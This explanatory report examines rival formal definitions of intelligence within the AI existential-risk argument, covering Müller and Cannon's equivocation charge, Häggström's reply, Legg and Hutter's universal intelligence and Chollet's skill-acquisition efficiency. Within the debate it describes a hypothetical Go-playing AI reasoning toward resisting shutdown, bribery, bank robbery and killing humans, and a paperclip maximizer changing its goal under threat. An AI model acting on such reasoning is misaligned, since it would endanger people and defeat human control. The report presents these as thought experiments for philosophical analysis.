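# Skill-acquisition efficiency and universal psychometrics as rival definitions of intelligence in the AI risk argument

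## The risk argument and the word "intelligence"

Intelligence has no agreed definition in people, animals or machines. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) partly because the word appears in several premises of an argument that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably final loss. In outline, the argument is that machines may become far more intelligent than people, that people could not control such machines, and that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Some critics think "intelligence" changes meaning between premises. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true.

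Researchers have proposed several formal definitions that might settle the matter. The best known measures intelligence as the reward that an agent earns across a very wide range of environments. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Specialists in psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, have extended their methods to machines. They infer what a system can do from its successes and failures on tasks of known difficulty. These approaches can rank the same systems differently, so the meaning and plausibility of each premise in the risk argument depend on which definition is used.

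### The argument and its three premises

Two philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced a scattered literature to a short argument:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

A superintelligence here is an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every domain. Müller and Cannon trace the reasoning behind the opening line to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed everyone at intellectual work could therefore design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same.

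That opening line contains two separable claims. The *growth premise* is that machine intelligence can go far past the human level, with each generation helping to build a more intelligent one. The *control premise* is that people could not control a system far more intelligent than they are. Müller and Cannon call both together the singularity claim, and this report separates them only for clarity. Growth might stall at a level where control was already difficult, or it might continue for a long time in systems that people could still switch off. A definition of intelligence can also support one premise without supporting the other.

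The remaining premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent. In the risk argument, the thesis counters the hope that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to be good, but it does not imply that bad goals are likely.

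Critics have also attacked other parts of the argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that evolved intelligence has values in it from the start because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) targets the further thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, including power. It argues that none of the leading defences establishes this thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument. Müller and Cannon instead think that each premise is true on its own reading, but deny that the premises fit together.

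### The charge of equivocation

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. For example, someone might argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises are acceptable, but the conclusion is false. It does not follow because "light" refers to weight in the first premise and colour in the second.

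Müller and Cannon fault the risk argument for using "intelligence" in two senses. When proponents explain why superintelligence would escape control, they start from human intelligence and imagine much more of it. This *general* intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. When proponents defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean a narrower *instrumental* intelligence. Bostrom describes it as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, that is, for finding good means to a given end. An agent could have any amount of it without ever examining the end itself.

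One could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a generally superintelligent machine would have plenty of both. Müller and Cannon anticipate this answer and reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, leaving the goals of the whole agent an open question.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level should be able to reflect on its goals and give them up, just as a person raised to count grains of sand could give up that goal. To save the orthogonality thesis, one would have to claim that such agents cannot reflect on their goals, can but would not, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the revision. Müller and Cannon think each of these claims conflicts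 with the fact that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Machines already have this at superhuman levels for some tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than people do and endangers nobody, because its calculations cover only the board. Proponents of the risk argument imagine a game-playing machine that works out that more computing power would improve its play, that it needs electricity, and that its opponent has weaknesses away from the board. Müller and Cannon object that such a machine has widened its *frame*, their word for the range of things that count as relevant to a problem. Widening the frame was supposed to be the mark of general intelligence. If a machine can widen its frame to include power stations and human psychology, why would the frame not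 also include its own goal?

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence. On the standard picture, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly cannot work out that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that killing all humans has negative utility, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon can find no principled place to draw the line between the thoughts it can have and those it cannot.

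They consider two ways of drawing it anyway. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so reflection on goals has nothing to discover. They answer that proponents should then state and defend this relativism openly, and that calling human extinction a "risk" would express only the speaker's own ethics. The second is to say that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and remain unmoved. They accept that this is possible but think it needs its own argument, and they point out that anyone who had such an argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They still accept that powerful instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they add that they may have missed something.

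One step in their case looks weak because they speak of a machine realising "what is relevant" as if relevance were a single thing. Electricity is relevant to winning at Go because a machine without power loses, but it is much less clear how the thought that Go hardly matters could be relevant to winning. A machine's frame can become very wide and still include only what serves the original goal.

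### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answers this argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that the premises must share one notion of intelligence, and argues that instrumental intelligence is the only kind that any of them requires. He cannot think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear example of one.

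He considers four possibilities. A superintelligence that could not reflect on its goals would fall short of people in one domain, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. A machine that revised its goals but did not act on the new ones would not have revised them, because in AI theory a goal is whatever the machine acts to bring about. He regards it as an open question whether superintelligent machines would often reflect on their final goals, and thinks the answer may depend on their design. The remaining question is whether reflection would lead a machine to revise its goal. A machine with the goal of making paperclips might be prompted to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would have to compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

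There are exceptions, and Häggström describes one. A more powerful AI, able to read the paperclip maker's code, orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The more powerful AI will destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip in sight if it refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker rewrites its own goal for the sake of paperclips, which shows that an AI can change even its final goal for instrumental reasons.

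Häggström separates two senses in which the thoughts on the two lists could be "accessible" to a machine. In the weak sense, a thought is accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true. Every thought on both lists is accessible in this sense, since people can consider them all and a superintelligence can do whatever people can. In the strong sense, the machine must also be able to conclude that the thought is true, and here more intelligence can make a thought less accessible. In his example, an intelligent agent does not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer games won, then for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, it is false that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. The human habit of revising goals may not be a sign of superior intelligence either. Häggström suggests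 that people try out one aim after another because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any.

All this depends on giving words like "better" a meaning relative to the agent's goal, and Häggström sees that a moral realist will refuse. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who learns them must act on them. He calls this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip maker gives up paperclips, and his defence fails. He admits that his argument is somewhat circular at this point, because it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible, which is part of what the package denies. He doubts that the package is true but will not give it a probability of zero or one, and infers that the risk is above zero. That is a modest result. (His own estimate,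 around 10 per cent for the next hundred years, rests on other work.)

Häggström seems to have the stronger argument in the exchange over equivocation. A machine can reason about the whole world in the service of one fixed goal, so the premises can all use "intelligence" in the same sense. They may still not all be true in that sense. "Ability to find means to given ends" has no unit, so we can't use it to tell how far beyond people a machine could go, or how much of the ability would put one out of control.

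A formal definition could fill this gap if it named one quantity and kept it fixed through all three premises. That quantity would have to be capable of rising far above the human level. A large amount of it would have to make a system hard to control without determining the system's final goal. Such a definition would turn the premises into claims about the same thing, so that someone who doubts one of them knows what evidence would bear on it, though it could not make them true. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concedes that "intelligence" has too many connotations and offers "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" as a better term. This narrows the concept but does not provide a way to measure it.

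### Algorithmic complexity

Legg and Hutter (2007) do provide a measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) groups this with a similar definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell under the name "instrumentality thesis", the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent might have. Legg and Hutter then turned their definition into an equation, which required a way to measure how complex an environment is.

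They used algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Strings of the same length can differ greatly in complexity. Suppose two strings are each a trillion binary digits long. One consists entirely of zeros. A very short program can produce it by printing "0" a trillion times in a loop, so its complexity is tiny. The other begins 111010110000010 and continues with no pattern, like a record of coin tosses. In all likelihood no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it, in which case its complexity is about a trillion bits.

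In symbols, the complexity of a string $x$ is

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. A different reference machine gives different values, but only up to a fixed amount, because one machine can run programs written for another with the help of a translator program, and the translator's length does not depend on $x$. There is a harder limitation: no algorithm can calculate $K$ for every string. One can only approximate it.

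### Universal intelligence, term by term

In each cycle of Legg and Hutter's set-up, the *environment* sends the *agent* an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. In their example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The observation is how the coins land, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins another guess may be better, and a good agent will notice this after some rounds and change its policy.

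The score of an agent $\pi$, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward that agent $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$ over its whole future. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. They avoided the more usual method of discounting later rewards at a fixed rate because any such rate sets a planning horizon (a discount factor of 0.95 gives about 20 cycles), and they did not want the definition to depend on the choice of horizon.

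$E$ is the infinite set of all environments that meet this condition and that a computer could in principle simulate. It contains chess, the coin game and a vast number of environments that nobody has thought of.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives each environment $\mu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the environment's algorithmic complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one of 20 bits about one millionth. The weights must be unequal because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would have an infinite total. Legg and Hutter justify this particular weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58, but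 testers would mark 58 wrong. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents, on average, for making the same choice as people do here.

The sign $\sum$ means adding up the expected rewards after multiplying each by its weight. An agent that acts at random scores close to the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because it earns almost nothing outside chess, and chess is only one environment with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in nearly every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but nobody could build it because it is not computable. Legg and Hutter do not claim to know where people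 would fall on the scale. They even wonder whether a human would score much above some machine learning algorithms, given how specialised the brain is for signals from human senses.

The agent enters this formula only through its expected reward. Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the history so far, and the formula has no term for whatever produces that rule. This has two convenient consequences for the risk argument.

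$\Upsilon$ gives the risk argument a single scale. It scores an agent on its own, whereas an IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. "Far more intelligent" therefore has a definite meaning even for machines that nobody has built yet, and the growth premise can at least be stated precisely. But the scale depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing that machine shifts complexity by a fixed number of bits, and because complexity sits in an exponent, a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew of the problem and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that this dependence makes the measure "entirely subjective". That conclusion is hard to dismiss because Hutter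 also co-wrote the original paper.

Another problem with the weights, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, is that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Two agents could differ enormously in how they handle complex environments and still receive nearly the same score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It approves of tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematics. The measure is also difficult to apply. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test and began by acknowledging that the quantity is only asymptotically computable, meaning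 that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish.

The other convenience is that goals come from outside the agent. The environment supplies the reward, so whoever specifies the environment specifies the goal, and the agent only has to collect as much reward as it can. It gains nothing by asking whether the reward is worth having, unless asking increases the reward. This is Müller and Cannon's instrumental intelligence in mathematical form. It meets one of the requirements on a common definition almost by construction, since a high score doesn't show which goals the agent would pursue if it could choose them.

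The formula ignores how an agent came by its performance, and Legg and Hutter defend this omission. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They apply the same reasoning to a machine that only looks up answers in an impossibly large table prepared in advance. If it succeeds across a wide range of environments, it has a high score, and they "simply do not care" how it does so. Speed of learning can affect the score. In one of their examples, the available reward halves with every cycle, so an agent that wastes the first ten cycles has less than a thousandth of the total left to win. But a program whose designers foresaw the simple environments and wrote in the answers can equal or beat one that worked them out from experience. Chollet's definition measures the difference between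 those two programs.

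## Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Developers can give a machine the answers to a test by writing them into its program, or by training it on so many examples that little in the test is new to it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet complained that AI researchers were measuring *skill*, or how well a finished program performs one task, and that skill looks the same whether or not the machine worked the task out for itself. A system's *priors*, in his terms, are the relevant information it holds before it starts learning a task. ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, still repeats his argument that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself can generalize.

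One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet thinks people overrate machine feats such as playing strong chess because they judge machines as they judge each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned the game, and learning it takes abilities that are useful elsewhere. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have done all the thinking.

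Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Efficiency is how much skill the system gains for the priors and experience it uses, with more credit when the test demands something unlike the training. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they could not prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. It describes Chollet's as rejecting an assumption that all the others share, that intelligence is a quantity of performance.

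### Systems and skill programs

Chollet's formal version involves a task, an intelligent system, and the programs that the system writes. A task, such as chess or a video game, generates *situations*, which in chess are positions on the board. The task also scores each response and gives feedback, which may reveal the score immediately, only partly, or after a delay, as when a player discovers at move 40 that move 12 was a mistake.

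The intelligent system responds to situations only through a *skill program* that it generates. In one of Chollet's illustrations, the intelligent system is the algorithm that builds and trains a neural network for a game, and the skill program is the trained network that plays it. A skill program can have a working memory, so it can handle a series of connected situations, such as the successive moves of a game, without further input from the intelligent system.

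In the *training phase*, the task produces a situation and the system writes a skill program without having seen it. The program responds to the situation, and the task scores the response and sends feedback. The system then updates itself based on the situation, response and feedback, and the cycle repeats with a new situation and a new program. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a *curriculum*. It can depend on the learner, because the system's responses may affect which situations come next.

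When training ends, the system writes one last program. In the *evaluation phase*, that program responds to a new series of situations without further input from the system. The program's skill is its total score in an evaluation, averaged over all the evaluations that the task could generate.

The division between the system and its skill program is artificial for a person, who does not write a separate program before playing chess. Chollet uses the skill program to represent what a learner can do at one task at one moment. He also simplifies by having the system start every new task with only its built-in priors, although he says the set-up could be extended to learners that carry knowledge from task to task. As a further simplification, he assumes, without modelling why, that the system aims to write good programs.

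### Generalization difficulty

The formulas need one addition to the idea of algorithmic complexity. Kolmogorov also considered the length of the shortest program that produces a string $x$ when it receives another string $y$ for free. This is the *conditional complexity* $K(x \mid y)$. If $y$ is helpful, the program can be shorter than before. If $y$ is useless, the program can ignore it. Kolmogorov called the saving, $K(x) - K(x \mid y)$, the amount of information in $y$ about $x$, as *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) recounts. (Chollet writes $H$ for algorithmic complexity, where Legg and Hutter write $K$.)

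Chollet uses this to compare two programs. One, $Sol$, is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in evaluation. The other, $TrainSol$, is the shortest program that would have performed optimally on the training situations. The *generalization difficulty* of a task for a given system and curriculum is

$$GD = \frac{K(Sol \mid TrainSol,\, IS_0)}{K(Sol)}$$

where $IS_0$ is the intelligent system as it was before training. In words, $GD$ is the fraction of the solution that someone would still have to supply after receiving the best short summary of training and a copy of the untrained system. It is about 0 if the simplest behaviour that sufficed in training is still good enough in evaluation. It is about 1 if neither the training solution nor the initial system is any help.

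Chollet gives an example in which a learner has to label points on a line as true or false. In training, it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. A very short program fits both points by answering "true" for every number above zero, but it fails in evaluation on −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have succeeded, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

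This seems to conflict with Occam's razor, on which Legg and Hutter based their weights. Chollet replies that the simplest program that fits past data leaves out everything the data did not require, some of which may be needed later, so a program prepared for surprises takes extra bits. His example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that it usually does. If the label of −0.1 had been "false", the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong.

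Chollet also defines a version of $GD$ that leaves out $IS_0$ and measures only how far evaluation departs from training. Under that version, a task would still count as difficult even if a developer had foreseen the evaluation and built the answers into the system. When the formula includes $IS_0$, anything the developer built in reduces the difficulty. Chollet calls the version with $IS_0$ *developer-aware* generalization difficulty and uses it in his measure of intelligence, which therefore gives credit only for handling situations that neither the system nor its developer had met.

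### Priors and experience

Priors are Kolmogorov's information in the initial system about the solution, as a fraction of the whole solution:

$$P = \frac{K(Sol) - K(Sol \mid IS_0)}{K(Sol)}$$

A system that starts with nothing useful has a $P$ of about 0, and one that contains the complete solution has a $P$ of about 1. Only relevant information counts, so a large system does not have a high $P$ just because it is large. For example, storing an encyclopaedia of botany has almost no effect on a system's $P$ for chess, apart from the few bits it takes to find the useful information among the rest.

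*Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning. Chollet calculates it one training step at a time. Let $IS_t$ be the system at step $t$, and $data_t$ the situation, response and feedback that it receives at that step. Then

$$E = \frac{1}{K(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ K(Sol \mid IS_t) - K(Sol \mid IS_t,\, data_t) \right]$$

The bracketed term is the number of bits by which the new data could shorten the remaining work if used perfectly, whether or not the system uses it. Noise adds nothing because it contains no information about the solution, and repeated data adds nothing if the system absorbed it the first time.

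This makes $E$ different from the length of training. Chollet describes a fixed curriculum of 100 steps from which a fast learner absorbs enough in the first ten. The other 90 steps give it no new information, so they do not count against it, whereas all 100 count against a slow learner that needs them all.

### The whole measure

For a system that has to reach a threshold of skill $\theta_T$ at each task $T$, Chollet defines intelligence as

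$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The core of the formula is the final fraction, in which all three quantities have the same denominator, $K(Sol)$, which cancels. This leaves the number of bits of the solution that training and the initial system do not explain, divided by the number of relevant bits that the system had or received. A system scores well by handling a lot that is new to it with little relevant information.

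The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches the threshold, and $p_C$ is the probability of curriculum $C$. If a system reaches the threshold 70 per cent of the time, the probabilities in its sum add up to 0.7. It gets no credit for the other 30 per cent, so one lucky run is not enough for full credit.

The formula then multiplies the result by $\theta_T$, the skill at the threshold, and by $\omega_T$, the value that the person doing the measuring places on reaching that threshold. The weight $\omega_T$ makes scores on unrelated scales comparable, such as points in chess and points in a video game. It also expresses which tasks matter, so someone interested in human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter in human life and zero to the rest. The operator $\mathrm{Avg}$ then takes the average over the *scope*, which is the set of tasks together with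 these values.

In ordinary language, Chollet summarizes intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns priors and experience into valuable new skills that take some adaptation to acquire.

### Three systems compared

Suppose that the threshold and the value of a task are both 1, and that each system is certain to go through one particular curriculum and reach the threshold. The score on that task is then simply $GD/(P+E)$. Here are three invented systems:

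| System | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Near-complete expert at the start | 0.9 | 0.05 | at most 0.1 | at most about 0.11 |

The quick learner and the slow learner start with the same amount of relevant knowledge, face the same generalization difficulty, and meet the same standard at the end. The quick learner scores five times as high because it needs much less experience.

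$E$ can exceed 1, the total information in the solution, because it includes the same information each time the system receives it, until the system absorbs it. Suppose a curriculum repeats one lesson nine times, and the lesson contains a fifth of the information in the solution. The quick learner absorbs the lesson the first time, so its $E$ is 0.2 and the other eight rounds add nothing. The slow learner retains nothing until the ninth round, so the same fifth is counted nine times and its $E$ is 1.8.

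The expert's low score follows from a limit on $GD$. Extra information can never make the shortest program longer by more than a small constant $c$, because a program can ignore what it does not need. So someone who has both the training solution and the initial system needs at most about as many further bits as someone who has only the initial system:

$$K(Sol \mid TrainSol,\, IS_0) \le K(Sol \mid IS_0) + c$$

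Now divide both sides by $K(Sol)$. The left side becomes $GD$. By the definition of priors, $K(Sol \mid IS_0)/K(Sol)$ is $1 - P$. Therefore

$$GD \le 1 - P + \frac{c}{K(Sol)}$$

and the last term is negligible unless the solution is very short. In other words, $GD$ is at most about $1 - P$. A system that begins with nine tenths of the solution can have a generalization difficulty of at most about 0.1, and its score can be at most 0.1 divided by 0.95, or about 0.11. Prior knowledge therefore lowers the ceiling on the score twice, since it shrinks the largest possible numerator and enlarges the denominator.

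The quick learner's 1.5 leaves 60 per cent of the solution's information unexplained, since the learner had 20 per cent at the start and received another 20 per cent in training. Processing alone cannot have supplied the rest. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents the mathematician Leonid Levin's result that no deterministic procedure can increase the information in one string about another by more than a constant. A deterministic system that updates itself may keep or lose information about $Sol$, but it can hardly add any beyond what its data contained.

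If a deterministic learner ends with $Sol$ itself, $P + E$ must be at least about 1. Since $GD$ is at most about $1 - P$, the learner's score cannot be much above $1 - P$, which is less than 1. This limit is loose for a long curriculum, because the constants add up over many training steps. The quick learner can score 1.5 only if its final program differs from $Sol$ and still clears the threshold. Chollet's definitions allow this, since he uses $Sol$ as a reference for measurement and says that the system need not be able to produce that specific program. It is unclear how often a program with so little information about the shortest solution would pass on a real task. The three scores illustrate the arithmetic and the direction of each effect, and they are not evidence that 1.5 is typical for a fast learner.

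### Skill and intelligence come apart

AlphaGo is very skilled at Go. Chollet attributes that skill to the finished program and any intelligence to the process that produced it. He would not accept "AlphaGo plays Go better than anyone" as evidence that AlphaGo is highly intelligent, because the statement leaves out how much its developers built in and how much practice it needed.

In the extreme case, a system starts with the full solution to every task in the scope. $GD$ is then about 0 for each task, and so is the system's intelligence, even though the programs it writes may be perfect. Such a system would get full credit under Legg and Hutter's measure, which Chollet designed his measure to exclude. However, the value of Chollet's measure depends on when we start observing the system. A grandmaster's chess skill counts as learned if we observe from birth, but nearly all of it counts as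 priors if we start this morning. People dispute what should count as a prior, especially for systems that have already trained on a large part of the internet.

A similar problem arises when learning stops. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also defines a kind of acquisition efficiency, as the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. A deployed system that no longer learns has a current acquisition efficiency of zero. But the paper explicitly denies that the system's intelligence is then zero, and counts the structure it has already accumulated as a separate quantity. The two quantities are like the flow of water into a tank and the amount of water in the tank.

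Chollet's measure of intelligence does not include the skill of a finished program, though that skill can be measured. This definition is consistent, and it is useful for learning which research methods produce good learners, but it is less useful for learning what a system can do now. Two systems with the same score may write programs that differ greatly in skill if one system has had a thousand times more opportunity to learn.

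### Shared scopes and fixed thresholds

Chollet's score for a system depends on which tasks it is averaged over. He gives each system its own scope, made up of the tasks that have some value and that the system can learn to a sufficient standard. If we averaged each system only over its own scope, a program that could learn only noughts and crosses, but learned it very efficiently, could outscore a person. Comparing two systems therefore requires a scope that they share.

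Chollet thinks the shared scope should be narrower than every possible task, which is nearly the scope that Legg and Hutter use. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all learning or search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if all problems are weighted equally. A method can therefore be good at some problems only by being worse at others. This applies to people too. They find close to the shortest possible route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do considerably worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

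Human intelligence is thus also specialised, although its scope is wide. Chollet concludes that researchers who want human-like general intelligence should test machines on tasks that matter to people and compare their performance with that of people. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition somewhat human-centred. Chollet could agree, since his formula explicitly includes the choice of tasks, and anyone can change it. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, also uses humans as the standard when it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

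Comparisons also need a fixed level of skill. Chen gives the example of two students. Student A learns very quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90 per cent of the material. Student B starts more slowly but learns the last 10 per cent faster than A. Chen thinks the definition gives no good way to decide which student is more intelligent, because it assumes a constant rate of learning.

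Chollet's formula measures how much information each student needed to reach a stated threshold, and it does not assume any particular shape for the learning curve. Other things being equal, A scores higher if the threshold is 80 per cent, but B may score higher if it is 99 per cent, because B may have needed less information in total to reach it. Chen's example still shows that "A learns more efficiently than B" is incomplete without stating how much they have to learn, and the formula does not specify which threshold to choose.

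Chollet's second version of the measure replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill a given system can reach. This version describes a single system well but is a poor basis for comparing systems. Suppose one system can reach at most 60 points at a task, with a $P + E$ of 0.5, while another reaches 90 points with a $P + E$ of 1.5. If $GD$ and the value weight are the same for both, the weaker system scores twice as high, because $60 / 0.5 = 120$ and $90 / 1.5 = 60$. With a fixed threshold of 80 points, the weaker system would not qualify.

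Another reason to fix the threshold is that $GD$, $P$ and $E$ are all fractions of $Sol$, the shortest program that reaches a particular level of skill. At a different level, $Sol$ may be a different program. If it is, two systems measured at different thresholds would have scores relative to different solutions, and there would be no reason to expect those scores to be comparable.

The threshold $\theta_T$ is the same for every system that passes, so a program that far exceeds it gets no extra credit. This is a drawback for anyone interested in very capable machines, because they have to raise the threshold and measure again to capture the difference.

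### Can anyone calculate it?

All the quantities in the core of the measure depend on algorithmic complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general, and on the choice of reference machine. Gurevich (2024) shows in *On a measure of intelligence* that the choice of machine, or equivalently of programming language, can greatly change the result. Suppose that in one language the numerator of a task's generalization difficulty ($GD$) is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits. $GD$ is then 0.01, which is almost no difficulty. In another language, where every complexity is a million bits greater, $GD$ for the same task is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost the maximum of 1.

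Gurevich uses the version of $GD$ without the initial system, but his point also applies to the developer-aware version. Changing the language can even change the ranking of the three systems in the table. Suppose $Sol$ is 100 bits long in the original language. The quick learner's score is then 60 unexplained bits divided by 40 bits of priors and experience. In Gurevich's second language, the numerator grows by a million bits. The denominator stays at 40 because priors and experience are differences between complexities, so the extra million cancels. The quick learner now scores about 25,000, the expert about 10,500, and the slow learner about 5,000. The expert, which previously ranked last, now ranks above the slow learner.

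Nobody would choose a language that adds a million bits to everything, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a language with as little built-in information as possible. With a sensible language and long solutions, the distortion may be small. But he adds that no computable function stays within any fixed error of the true complexity for all strings, so one cannot even approximate the score within a known margin of error. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and thinks it serves Chollet's approach more as inspiration than as a foundation. That seems fair, since the argument that developers can buy skill does not depend on the formulas. The formulas specify which quantities a fair test would have to control.

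Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to make the framework computable. Their systems read an English description of a task, such as finding and playing a video online, and write a program by connecting ready-made components into a network. A scoring function compares the structure of this network with that of a reference program, without running either. The same function provides a proxy for generalization difficulty, based on how far a new task is from its nearest neighbours in the training set. The g-index combines performance, generalization difficulty and the amount of training data into a single number.

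Venkatasubramanian and colleagues made the g-index computable by replacing the shortest possible solution with a particular reference solution. A system that solved the task in an unexpected way could score lower as a result. They reduce this risk by restricting the components so that there is usually one obvious way to write each program, but this leaves less room for the kind of adaptation that Chollet wanted to reward.

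The ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 test counts the actions, rather than the bits, that a person or a machine needs to solve an unfamiliar game on first contact. This count leaves a good deal out, but it works for both people and machines, whereas nobody knows how to measure $P$ and $E$ in a human brain.

### Not the "one true" definition

Chollet offers his definition as a useful change of perspective for researchers who want to build more flexible machines, not as the "one true" definition of intelligence, and he says that other choices are possible even within that perspective. His formula measures efficiency only in the use of information, so a system that learned from very little data would get the same score even if it used an enormous amount of computing power. He suggests that one could add terms for computation, time, energy or the risks a learner runs while gathering experience, such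 as the risk of poisoning when an animal eats unfamiliar berries to learn which are safe.

Gurevich finds it hard to deny that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling" everyday notion reduces to it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion, Valiant granted that Chollet has a model but asked "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" Valiant thinks it hard to argue that any model of intelligence matches the common use of the word, and that whoever proposes one should say what important phenomenon it captures.

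## Objections to skill-acquisition efficiency

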